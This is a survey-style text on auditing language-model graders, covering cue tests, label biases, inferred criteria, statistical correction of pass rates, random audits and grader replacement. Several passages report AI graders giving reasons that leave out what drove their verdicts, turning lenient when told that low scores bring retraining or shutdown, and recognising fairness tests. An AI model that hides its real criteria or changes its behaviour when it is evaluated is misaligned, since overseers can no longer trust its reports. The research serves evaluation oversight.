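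Each benchmark has 900 attempts spread over 30 tasks, but all the attempts at a task face the same tests, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 900. If the false rejections came from seven unfair tasks, the 95% interval for the share of unfair tasks would run from about 10% to 42%. The language model's mistakes would add to the uncertainty. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

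Another reason for caution is that correcting the best score of 80.3% with Rogan and Gladen's formula and VentureBeat's two rates gives (0.803 − 0.085)/(0.76 − 0.085), or 106%, which is impossible. The sample may have contained unusually many unfair tasks, or the tests may reject the best model's correct patches less often than other models', as would happen if it had seen more of the original fixes.

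## Finding the criteria a language-model grader does not state, 2023 to 2026

A language-model grader is a language model asked to score outputs or to pass or fail them. The standard it applies depends on its training as well as its instructions, and nobody has a list of what it learned in training. Nobody can read that standard the way they can open a software test and see that it requires a function called `get_annotation`.

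In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the text a grader receives into instructions, a question and the response to judge. The instructions may include a rubric, a list of criteria that is the stated standard. The grader scores the response, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two, and usually adds a short reason. To find out what besides the rubric affects the verdict, the grader's owner might start by reading these reasons.

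### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on the text so far. When a grader gives its verdict before its reason, as many do, the reason can't have caused the verdict and is instead a plausible justification for it. If the model reasons first, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but it may still leave out other influences.

The reasons a grader gives can also include things that had little effect on its decision. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examines graders that compare spoken answers, including pairs in which one clip repeats itself and the other is concise, and reports figures for two of the graders.

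| Grader | Reasons that mention repetition | Repetitive clip loses when the reason mentions repetition | Repetitive clip loses otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 21.8% | 78.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 16.9% | 2.3% |

GRM marked down the repetitive clip in about 64% of comparisons, but nearly three-quarters of those verdicts came with reasons that didn't mention repetition. Gemini 3.1's reasons mentioned it more often, but even then the repetitive clip rarely lost. Someone who read only the reasons would conclude that Gemini 3.1 was stricter about repetition, although GRM was. Some of the concise clips may have won under GRM for other reasons, so it would take an experiment to show what caused any particular verdict.

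### How a cue test works

In a cue test, an auditor changes one feature that shouldn't matter and checks whether the verdict changes:

1. Record the grader's verdicts on a set of responses.
2. Change one feature, or cue, in each prompt and keep everything else the same.
3. Record the verdicts again and count how many changed.
4. Run the original prompts a second time, to see how many verdicts change with no cue at all.

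The last step is necessary because many graders don't always give the same verdict on the same input. Ye and colleagues therefore calculate the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added and the share that stay the same when the grader judges the unchanged answers again. If a grader repeats 95% of its verdicts on unchanged answers but only 80% after someone inserts a fake citation into the weaker answer, the citation probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference.

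They list 12 features to test, including the order of the answers, their length, their emotional tone and a claim that most people prefer one of them. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google published guidance with a similar list in October 2026. The guidance warns that graders may also give too much weight to grammar and formatting and may favor answers from related models.

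Some of these features are hard to change without changing something else. Ye and colleagues had a language model lengthen answers without adding information, but the longer version might also be easier to follow. Some web pages may likewise have become easier to follow when researchers rewrote them in Wikipedia's style. Attaching a label to an answer avoids this problem because the answer stays the same.

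In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models as graders using made-up labels. Each grader chose the better of two responses and gave a brief reason. The researchers added two sentences after the responses, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". The labels covered the response's source and date and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

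The graders judged each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time but the responses in the same order. Suppose a grader picks the first response in 60 of 100 pairs when it is labeled "2025" and the second is labeled "1950", and in 30 pairs when the labels are swapped. The shift is 30 percentage points in favor of text labeled as newer. A tendency to pick whichever response comes first raises both counts equally, so it doesn't affect the shift.

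This table gives the results for creative writing. Each cell has the shift in percentage points, followed by the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

| Grader | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
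| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

Qwen3's 74-point shift means that swapping the education labels changed at least 74 of the 100 verdicts. The researchers collected two reasons per pair, and 26 of the 200 reasons (13%) mentioned education. So in at least 48 pairs, the verdict changed but neither reason mentioned education.

Graders' reasons mentioned the labels more often for factual answers, but the labels still affected the verdicts. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3's reasons and 46% of Gemma 3's, and their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons for factual answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

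Gender and ethnicity had little effect on any of the graders. The gender shifts ranged from 6 points in favor of women to 4 in favor of men, which chance could produce with 100 pairs. If ten verdicts changed at random, each equally likely to go either way, the shift could fall anywhere between about −6 and +6 points.

The grader's owner has to decide whether the larger shifts are a fault. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and nothing in the prompt told the graders to ignore the labels, so using the date can be reasonable. It is harder to justify for creative writing, where the date produced a 71-point shift in Claude 3 Haiku. An owner who objects can remove dates and author details from the prompt. The six models are fairly old, so an owner would need to repeat the test to know whether the grader in use has similar shifts.

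### Telling the grader what is at stake

A prompt can also describe the consequences of the grader's verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some responses were harmless, some were plainly dangerous, and others were borderline, such as an accurate account, without safety advice, of which household chemicals react with each other.

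Each grader judged every response under four sets of instructions, making 18,240 judgments. The neutral version told the grader only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The largest drop in unsafe ratings that Gupta and colleagues highlight was for DeepSeek-R1-32B on borderline responses to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model rated 33.1% of the responses unsafe under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. The researchers had expected the deployment instructions to make graders stricter, since a mistake would reach more people.

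The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across HarmBench and WildGuard, a second collection, but their detailed results don't support these figures. Averaging those results over the four response types and three kinds of consequence gives the following percentage-point changes in the share of responses called unsafe.

| Grader | HarmBench | WildGuard |
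|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

All three graders became more lenient on HarmBench, but only DeepSeek-V3 clearly did so on WildGuard, so an owner can't assume that mentioning consequences will always make a grader more lenient.

The experiment also doesn't show that the consequences caused the effect. The three versions had similar effects on average, although one offered a reward and the others threatened a penalty. All three began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an important evaluation, while the neutral version had no such text. A fourth version with an equally solemn but irrelevant sentence would test whether any extra context has the same effect.

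Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a grader's reasoning will not expose this kind of bias. However, the search itself may have failed. Its terms included "consequence" and "production", and a model reasoning about thousands of responses to harmful requests would probably use one of those words occasionally for ordinary reasons. Running the search on a few passages that contain the words would show whether it works.

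### Effects that the audit creates

A cue test can find a bias that doesn't exist. Rating scales are one possible cause, because they have fixed ends.

When many answers already have the top score, an auditor might conclude that showing a grader someone else's earlier score makes it harsher, even if it only makes the grader's scores less steady. Suppose that seeing the earlier score moves half of the grader's scores up by a point and half down. Answers that had a 3 still average 3. But answers that had a 5, the top score, can't go up, so half stay at 5 and half fall to 4, an average drop of 0.5. If 60% of the answers started at 5 and the rest at 3, the auditor would find an average drop of 0.3 points.

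*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether the top of the scale could explain its finding that graders' scores fell in such an experiment. The results covered 160 combinations of model and task, on a scale that ended at 5. For every point further from the top, the drop was about 0.2 points smaller (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41), as one would expect if the limit contributed. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations that weren't near the top, with an average drop of 0.23 points across all 60, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The effect also varies between models. Two Llama models tested separately changed by less than 0.02 points.

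An auditor also needs to compare any shift in scores with the gap between right and wrong answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested graders on answers already known to be right or wrong. The right ones averaged 3.91 out of 5 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A cue that moves scores by 0.15 points therefore covers about 9% of the gap without the correct answer in the prompt and under 5% with it. But including the correct answer also puts right answers, on average, only 0.1 points below the top of the scale, so a cue that raises their scores would barely register.

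An auditor can also test whether the direction of a scale's numbering affects a grader's judgments. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed a scale's numbering but kept the meaning of each level, so that a low number meant what a high one had meant. It compared the resulting changes with those from repeating the grading unchanged, so that a grader's ordinary inconsistency wouldn't count as an effect of the numbering.

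Faulty test materials can produce much larger false effects. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an audit of whether graders could recognize made-up answers in Turkish and English. A length limit meant for the graders' verdicts also applied to the model writing the made-up answers and cut some of them to a few words. The audit then found a 32-point difference between the languages. Because the difference was statistically robust, a significance test did not reveal the error, but reading a sample of the test answers would have.

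Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found several such problems in tests for discrimination. Lukk (2026) had reported that models deciding on charitable aid favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of these applicants when they ranked requests side by side. To see whether this happens elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies to five recent models. The applications were the same except for names that suggested the applicant's race and gender.

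None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first among four applicants, however, raised an applicant by about 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was about twice the largest difference between groups, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was really larger. An auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this effect for discrimination.

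The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But the two groups of names were on different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the relative drop shrank to 0.01 points.

Side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical applications were also hard to interpret. The models were allowed to declare a tie and did so every time, whether the applications differed by the applicant's race or by a hobby. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie might therefore mean that the model had no preference or that it recognized the test. Vohra and Ravikiran instead compared applications of varying quality and moved the names between prompts,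 so that no single prompt looked like a test. The models then never tied all the applicants, and in open questions they described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests.

They also checked that their method could find a bias by adding known differences to the rankings. The method estimated an added difference of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller difference included zero, so the method could miss a bias of that size. Any audit that reports finding no bias should include a check like this.

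### Inferring rules from past verdicts

Cue tests can only examine criteria the auditor has thought of. An auditor can instead start with many past verdicts and infer the rules that would produce them.

Findeis and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The name refers to a training method in which a model follows a written list of principles, called a constitution. Their procedure starts from pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred:

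1. A language model looks at the pairs and suggests principles that might explain the choices, such as "pick the more concise response".
2. The procedure groups similar suggestions together and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it predicts the recorded choice.
4. The principles that predict best become the constitution.

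Another model then uses the constitution to judge pairs, and the researchers count how often its choices match the recorded ones. The method produces rules that an owner can read and object to, but a language model has to generate them first. If a grader's verdicts depend on something that is hard to put into words, the model may never generate a rule for it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this limitation in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They convert each response in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, then subtract one list from the other. An algorithm called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each pair's difference using a few recurring features. The researchers use a language model only after this step, to describe each feature in words based on examples. They then estimate how strongly each feature predicts which response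 people chose.

They applied this method to seven collections of human preferences. A few features accounted for most of what an ordinary predictive model could learn from the data. Reddit users tended to prefer jokes and informal writing, while annotators in two other collections tended to prefer responses without them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, often voted against responses that refused a request, even when the alternative was toxic. A grader trained on such votes may penalize refusals even though nobody wrote that rule down.

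Movva and colleagues also distinguish what people prefer from what a collection of response pairs can reveal about their preferences. If the two responses in every pair are about the same length, the verdicts can't show whether the grader favors long ones. An auditor should therefore check how the responses differ before concluding that the grader doesn't use a criterion.

A rule inferred in either way may only correlate with the one the grader applies. Suppose a grader always picks the longer of two answers, and an auditor has 1,000 of its verdicts. In 900 pairs, only the longer answer gives an example. In the other 100, only the shorter answer does. The rule "prefers answers with examples" will correctly predict 90% of the verdicts, although examples have no effect on this grader. If the auditor never thinks of length, this rule will appear to be the grader's criterion.

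More verdicts of the same kind won't help, because the rule will keep predicting about 90% of them correctly. The auditor can examine the 100 pairs in which the two features point in opposite directions, where the rule about examples is always wrong. In practice there may be few such pairs, and they may differ in other ways too. Creating them with a cue test, by adding an example to an answer and cutting the same number of words elsewhere, is more reliable. The two methods work well together because inference suggests criteria that nobody thought to test, and the cue test shows which ones affect the verdict.

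### Standards that people haven't settled

All these methods assume that the owner can look at a criterion and decide whether it belongs in the standard. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out only while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automated graders. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some of the new criteria were responses to particular outputs that the participants could hardly have anticipated.

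Drift in a labeler's criteria can make a good grader look faulty. Suppose someone labels 100 customer-service replies and decides after the first 40 that a reply mustn't promise a refund. If a tenth of the replies promise one, about four of the first 40 are labeled "acceptable" under the old standard. A grader that follows the final standard perfectly would reject those four, and an auditor would count them as false rejections. Relabeling the early replies fixes this, and it is easier if the person has recorded when each criterion changed.

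People can also have a settled standard that permits more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this rating indeterminacy and notes that many rating tasks hide it by requiring a single rating. If a reply could reasonably count as either "polite" or "neutral", a person may choose one and the grader the other without either being wrong. Asking people to mark every rating they consider reasonable would show which disagreements matter.

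A detailed rubric may seem to prevent such problems, but a grader's verdicts don't necessarily follow from it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Graders compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

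predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style

They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever formula fit better. If the grader's verdicts depended only on its rubric scores, combined in a consistent way, the formula should explain nearly all the variation between verdicts. This table shows how much variation it left unexplained.

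| Grader | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

An owner who reads DeepSeek-R1's rubric scores learns little about how it reached its verdicts. Unstated criteria account for only part of what the scores leave unexplained. Some of the rest may be random variation, which a repeat run would reveal. The instructions also told graders to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A grader that gives more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in fiction is following those instructions, but a formula that uses the same weights for every subject would leave part of its verdicts unexplained. Fitting a separate formula for each subject would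 show how large this effect is.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the five criteria produced very similar rankings of the competing models. Most pairs of rankings had correlations above 0.93. The graders may have formed one general impression and repeated it five times, which psychologists call a halo effect. Alternatively, the better models may have been better on all five criteria.

Human graders show halo effects too, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) leaves open whether those of models are stronger. A comparison of essay scores from different rubrics suggested that the models' halo effects were at least as strong as those of trained people. But when people and models used the same rubric, no model showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible of the human raters.

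An auditor can also run a cue test by adding a factual error to a well-written answer without changing its style or length. If the grader scores the criteria separately, its correctness score should fall and its style score should stay about the same.

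## Measuring and limiting the errors of language-model graders, 2023 to 2026

A cue test can show that a grader responds to something it should ignore, but not how much its verdicts distort a score. Developers often report the share of outputs a grader passed as if it were the share that are correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction to these pass rates. Their example is a grader that passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. If one system is right 50% of the time and another 90%, this grader will pass 60% of the first system's outputs and 84% of the second's, shrinking the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

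### The price of a corrected pass rate

The correction requires the grader's true-pass and false-pass rates. To estimate them, people have to check a sample of outputs that the grader has also judged. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate how uncertain the corrected figure is:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + r²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (t − f)²

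Here r is the share of outputs that are correct. The grader judges M outputs and passes a share q of them. Its true-pass rate t is estimated from n₁ outputs that people judged correct, and its false-pass rate f from n₀ that they judged incorrect. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in q, t and f. As in the original correction, a small gap between t and f magnifies all three.

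Suppose 70% of a system's outputs are correct, and the grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. The grader judges 10,000 outputs, and people check 200, of which 140 are correct and 60 incorrect. If the system's accuracy is estimated by correcting the grader's overall pass rate for the errors found in the checked outputs, sampling error in that pass rate contributes only about 3% of the estimate's variance. The grader's measured pass rates on correct and incorrect outputs contribute equal shares of the rest. Running the grader on a million outputs would therefore narrow the 95% margin only from ±8.3 to ±8.2 percentage points.

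The same 200 human labels could instead go to a random sample of the system's outputs, with no grader at all.

| How the developer uses 200 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Check outputs directly, without a grader | ±6.4 points |
| Correct a grader that passes 90% of correct and 30% of incorrect outputs | ±8.3 points |
| Correct a grader that passes 95% of correct and 5% of incorrect outputs | ±3.5 points |

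To test how often real graders reduce the number of human labels needed, Choi and colleagues had eight language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 combinations of grader and answering model. They used the answer key in place of human checkers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, only 6 of the 56 combinations needed fewer human labels than direct checking did. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, none did. Even the result for those six is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the best possible split of labels between correct and incorrect outputs, and nobody knows which outputs are correct before checking them.

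A grader that usually agrees with the answer key may still save no work. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers matched the key 84% of the time, but correcting those verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed every answer would have matched the key about 81% of the time.

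The grader also costs money to run, so it saves money only when human labels are expensive enough. For the six favorable combinations, Choi and colleagues calculated break-even costs ranging from $0.09 to $21.55 per human label at October 2026 prices.

Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they compared seven graders with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Using the votes directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the seven. But on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, correcting GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than using human judgments alone, so whether a grader helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

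Developers who check outputs directly can sometimes get a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels by grouping the outputs before sampling. Choi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and drew a random sample from every group. Most of the models were overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the stated confidence only determines the groups. A simple random sample of 200 of GPT-5.5's answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping reduced this to 2.5 points when larger groups got more checks, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

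### Error rates that don't transfer

Human labels are expensive, so developers often measure a grader's error rates once and use them to correct the scores of many systems. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this correction fails for agents, language models that carry out a task in a series of steps. The grader reads a record of the steps and decides whether the agent succeeded. If the grader makes more mistakes on long records, its error rates will differ for an agent that takes more steps.

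Suppose a grader passes 90% of short successful runs, 50% of long successful runs and 10% of failed runs. A developer tests the grader on a sample in which a quarter of the successful runs are long, and gets a true-pass rate of 80% and a false-pass rate of 10%. The developer then uses these rates for two equally good agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
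| Share of successful runs that are long | 0% | 50% |
| Share of successful runs that the grader passes | 90% | 70% |
| Pass rate | 58% | 46% |
| Corrected success rate | 69% | 51% |

The grader's unequal error rates create a 12-point difference between the agents, which the correction widens to about 17 points. If agent B's true success rate were 70%, its corrected rate would be 60%, and it would still rank below agent A.

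More data won't fix this. Ameur and colleagues prove that as the samples grow, the corrected rate settles at the true rate plus a fixed error:

error = [r(tₐ − t) + (1 − r)(fₐ − f)] / (t − f)

Here r is the agent's true success rate, t and f are the rates the developer measured, and tₐ and fₐ are the grader's actual rates for this agent. For agent A the error is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.8)/0.7, or about 9 points. This error can occur even when the grader's input doesn't identify the agent.

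This problem may be much worse in real graders. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents, in which three graders passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. They didn't repeat the analysis, and length may not be the cause, since long runs may differ from short ones in other ways. The difference in rates affects the correction whatever its cause.

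Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large the resulting mistake can be by comparing a grader's verdicts with known answers. The grader, Mistral Large, marked two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro's biology questions. According to the known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
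|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One pair of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting the estimate with error rates shared across models moved it further from the true value, and the resulting interval still excluded that value. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the grader passed Gemma 3's correct answers only about 9 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones. The gap for Qwen 2.5 was 38 points.

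Fiedler recommends reporting this gap for each system and checking whether the gaps differ. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates between systems, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between their gaps was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

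### Checking the comparison itself

A grader's error rates can also differ between test conditions for the same system. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others pressed it to accept that the subject was real. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, using written rules and, for unclear cases, a language model. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference judgments, so the results measure agreement between machines.

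The scorer's measured precision, the share of its flags that the reference confirmed, depended heavily on the sample. For the neutral prompt, which asked only for reconsideration, precision was .667 in a sample with many difficult cases and .958 in a representative one.

Precision can change even if the error rates stay the same. A scorer that flags 95% of the responses that contain unsupported claims and 5% of the others has a precision of 95% when half of all responses contain such claims, but only 68% when a tenth do.

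In the representative sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference on 92%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses it flagged, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six conditions. Each rate is based on only 20 to 38 acceptable responses, and a test for differences among the six rates was inconclusive.

Stronger evidence comes from applying both the scorer and the reference to the same 300 combinations of model and question. A follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than the neutral one when measured by the scorer, but 2.3 points more (95% interval, −3.2 to +7.8) when measured by the reference. The scorer therefore made a small, uncertain effect look like a clear finding. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measures.

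Crayton also tried to correct one of those comparisons using separate error rates for each condition. The correction reduced the scorer's difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 because the error rates were estimated from only 48 responses per condition. Labeling the same cases in both conditions gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When the goal is to report a difference, labels are usually more useful for checking it directly than for estimating the scorer's error rates.

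### A random audit with known probabilities

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of each agent's own runs, so that no error rates have to transfer from one agent to another. Their method uses the grader's verdicts without relying on them:

1. Predict whether each run succeeded, using the grader's verdict and anything else known about the run, such as its length.
2. Set the probability that a person will check each run. It can vary between runs, but it must never be zero.
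3. Draw the runs to check at random, using those probabilities.
4. For each checked run, subtract the prediction from the human label and divide by the probability of checking that run.
5. Add these corrections to the predictions and divide the total by the number of runs.

Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and the auditor uses the verdicts as predictions. People check 60 of the 600 passes and find 9 that are really failures, each representing 10 runs. They also check 80 of the 400 failures and find 12 that are really successes, each representing 5 runs. The estimated number of successes is 600 − 90 + 60 = 570, or 57%.

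This is the weighting from the two-stream audit, extended to allow any prediction and any set of probabilities. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the checked runs correct for them on average. This correction requires knowing each run's probability of being checked. If reviewers choose runs that look suspicious, nobody can calculate how many other runs each one represents. The correction also requires that a run's own human label not influence its prediction.

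Ameur and colleagues compared the random audit with shared error rates on partly synthetic data for four agents. In 250 repetitions, shared rates never produced the correct ranking, and one agent's score was off by an average of 24.5 points. The random audit kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent.

An auditor could instead measure the grader's error rates separately for each type of run, but this takes many labels. In another simulation, the researchers divided runs into 48 types by length, subject and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs to be scored belonged to types with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. Even with 4,800 labels, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points for a random audit of 12% of runs. The researchers don't report how many runs that 12% came from, so we can't compare how many labels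 the two methods used.

Checking uncertain runs more often than clear ones can improve precision, but the gain here was small. When every run had the same chance of being checked, the variance was only about 8% higher than with the best possible set of probabilities. For many auditors, this simpler design will be good enough.

### Bounds that allow repeated looks

Auditors often check results as they come in and stop once the confidence interval seems decisive. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned check, and each further check raises the chance of at least one miss. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 runs each and recalculated the interval after every run. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Running confidence bounds, which allow for any number of checks, did so in 99.5%.

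One can think of these bounds as the result of betting against every possible success rate. To test whether an agent's true rate is 50%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1, bets 50 cents on a higher rate and 50 cents on a lower one, and leaves the money in after each run. In a simple version where people check every run, a success multiplies the first stake by 1.25 and the second by 0.75, and a failure does the reverse. If the true rate is 50%, these bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

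After 32 successes and 8 failures, the gambler has about $63, so the auditor rules out 50%. After 20 successes and 20 failures, the gambler has about 28 cents, and 50% remains possible. The auditor repeats this test for every rate from 0% to 100%, and the rates not yet ruled out form the bounds. When people check only some runs, the size of each gain or loss also depends on the prediction and the probability of checking, as in the random audit.

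The bounds are wider than an ordinary interval because they must remain valid whenever the auditor stops. They assume that the success rate stays the same throughout. If the developer updates the agent partway through, the guarantee no longer holds and the auditor has to start again.

### Replacing a grader

A system's score can also change when developers update the grader, even if the system's outputs stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as graders. They used three collections of paired responses with human preferences to test whether each larger model or newer release matched those preferences more often than the one before.

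Only two of the 18 such comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a collection that contains deliberately misleading responses, the smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% and the next model's was 61.7%. None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On another collection, the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below the smallest.

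Replacing a grader with an equally accurate one can change individual verdicts and how systems rank. Suppose each grader judges 800 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but only 700 of those outputs are the same. Switching graders then changes 200 pass-or-fail verdicts. If the changes affect one system more than others, its rank may change.

More accurate graders were less sensitive to the order of the responses. Reversing the order changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar and 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax releases.

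Asking one grader several times and taking a majority vote barely helped, because the grader tended to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared the actual accuracy of such votes with predictions. On LLMBar, the predictions were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent mistakes and by 0.8 when they allowed for repeated ones.

The software around a grader can add criteria too. When the researchers had two graders debate each response pair, final accuracy was up to 32 points higher than first-round accuracy. But if the software couldn't read a grader's first verdict, it recorded a vote for response A, and nobody logged how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from unreadable first-round verdicts. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the raw replies and reporting how the software handles ones it can't read.

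*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a replacement on a fixed set of items from the same subject area before using it for anything important. Both graders score these items, and the owner compares the results:

- If the new grader no longer separates items that the old one could tell apart, the owner shouldn't use it for these scores.
- If it separates them but ranks them differently, the owner should use it to rescore the old outputs as well.
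- If only the overall level has moved, adjusting the scores is enough.

If a new grader scores every test item 0.3 points lower than the old one, adding 0.3 points to each score corrects the difference. If it scores some items higher and others lower, no single adjustment can recover the old ranking. Matching the new grader's scores to the old one's keeps scores comparable over time, but the old grader may have been wrong, so the owner also needs human labels for some of the items.

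### Letting the grader abstain

An owner who needs reliable individual verdicts, not just an accurate average, can let the grader abstain when it is uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a way to do this with a limit on the error rate. They measure uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" when it gives its verdict. The owner sets the cutoff using outputs that already have labels:

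1. Record the grader's verdict and uncertainty for each labeled output.
2. Choose a possible cutoff and count the wrong verdicts among those with uncertainty at or below it.
3. Use Clopper and Pearson's method to calculate a 95% upper bound on the error rate for such verdicts.
4. Repeat for other cutoffs, and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts while its upper bound stays within the limit.

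Suppose the limit is 10% and a cutoff accepts 400 verdicts, of which 28 are wrong. The observed error rate is 7% and the upper bound is about 9.5%, so the cutoff qualifies. If 32 were wrong, the observed rate would be 8% and the upper bound about 10.6%, so the owner would need a stricter cutoff.

When the grader is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges the answer again, applying a second cutoff to the new verdict. If it is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person. In one test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, searching raised the share of answers that the model Qwen3-8B could judge within a 20% error limit from 5% to 74%.

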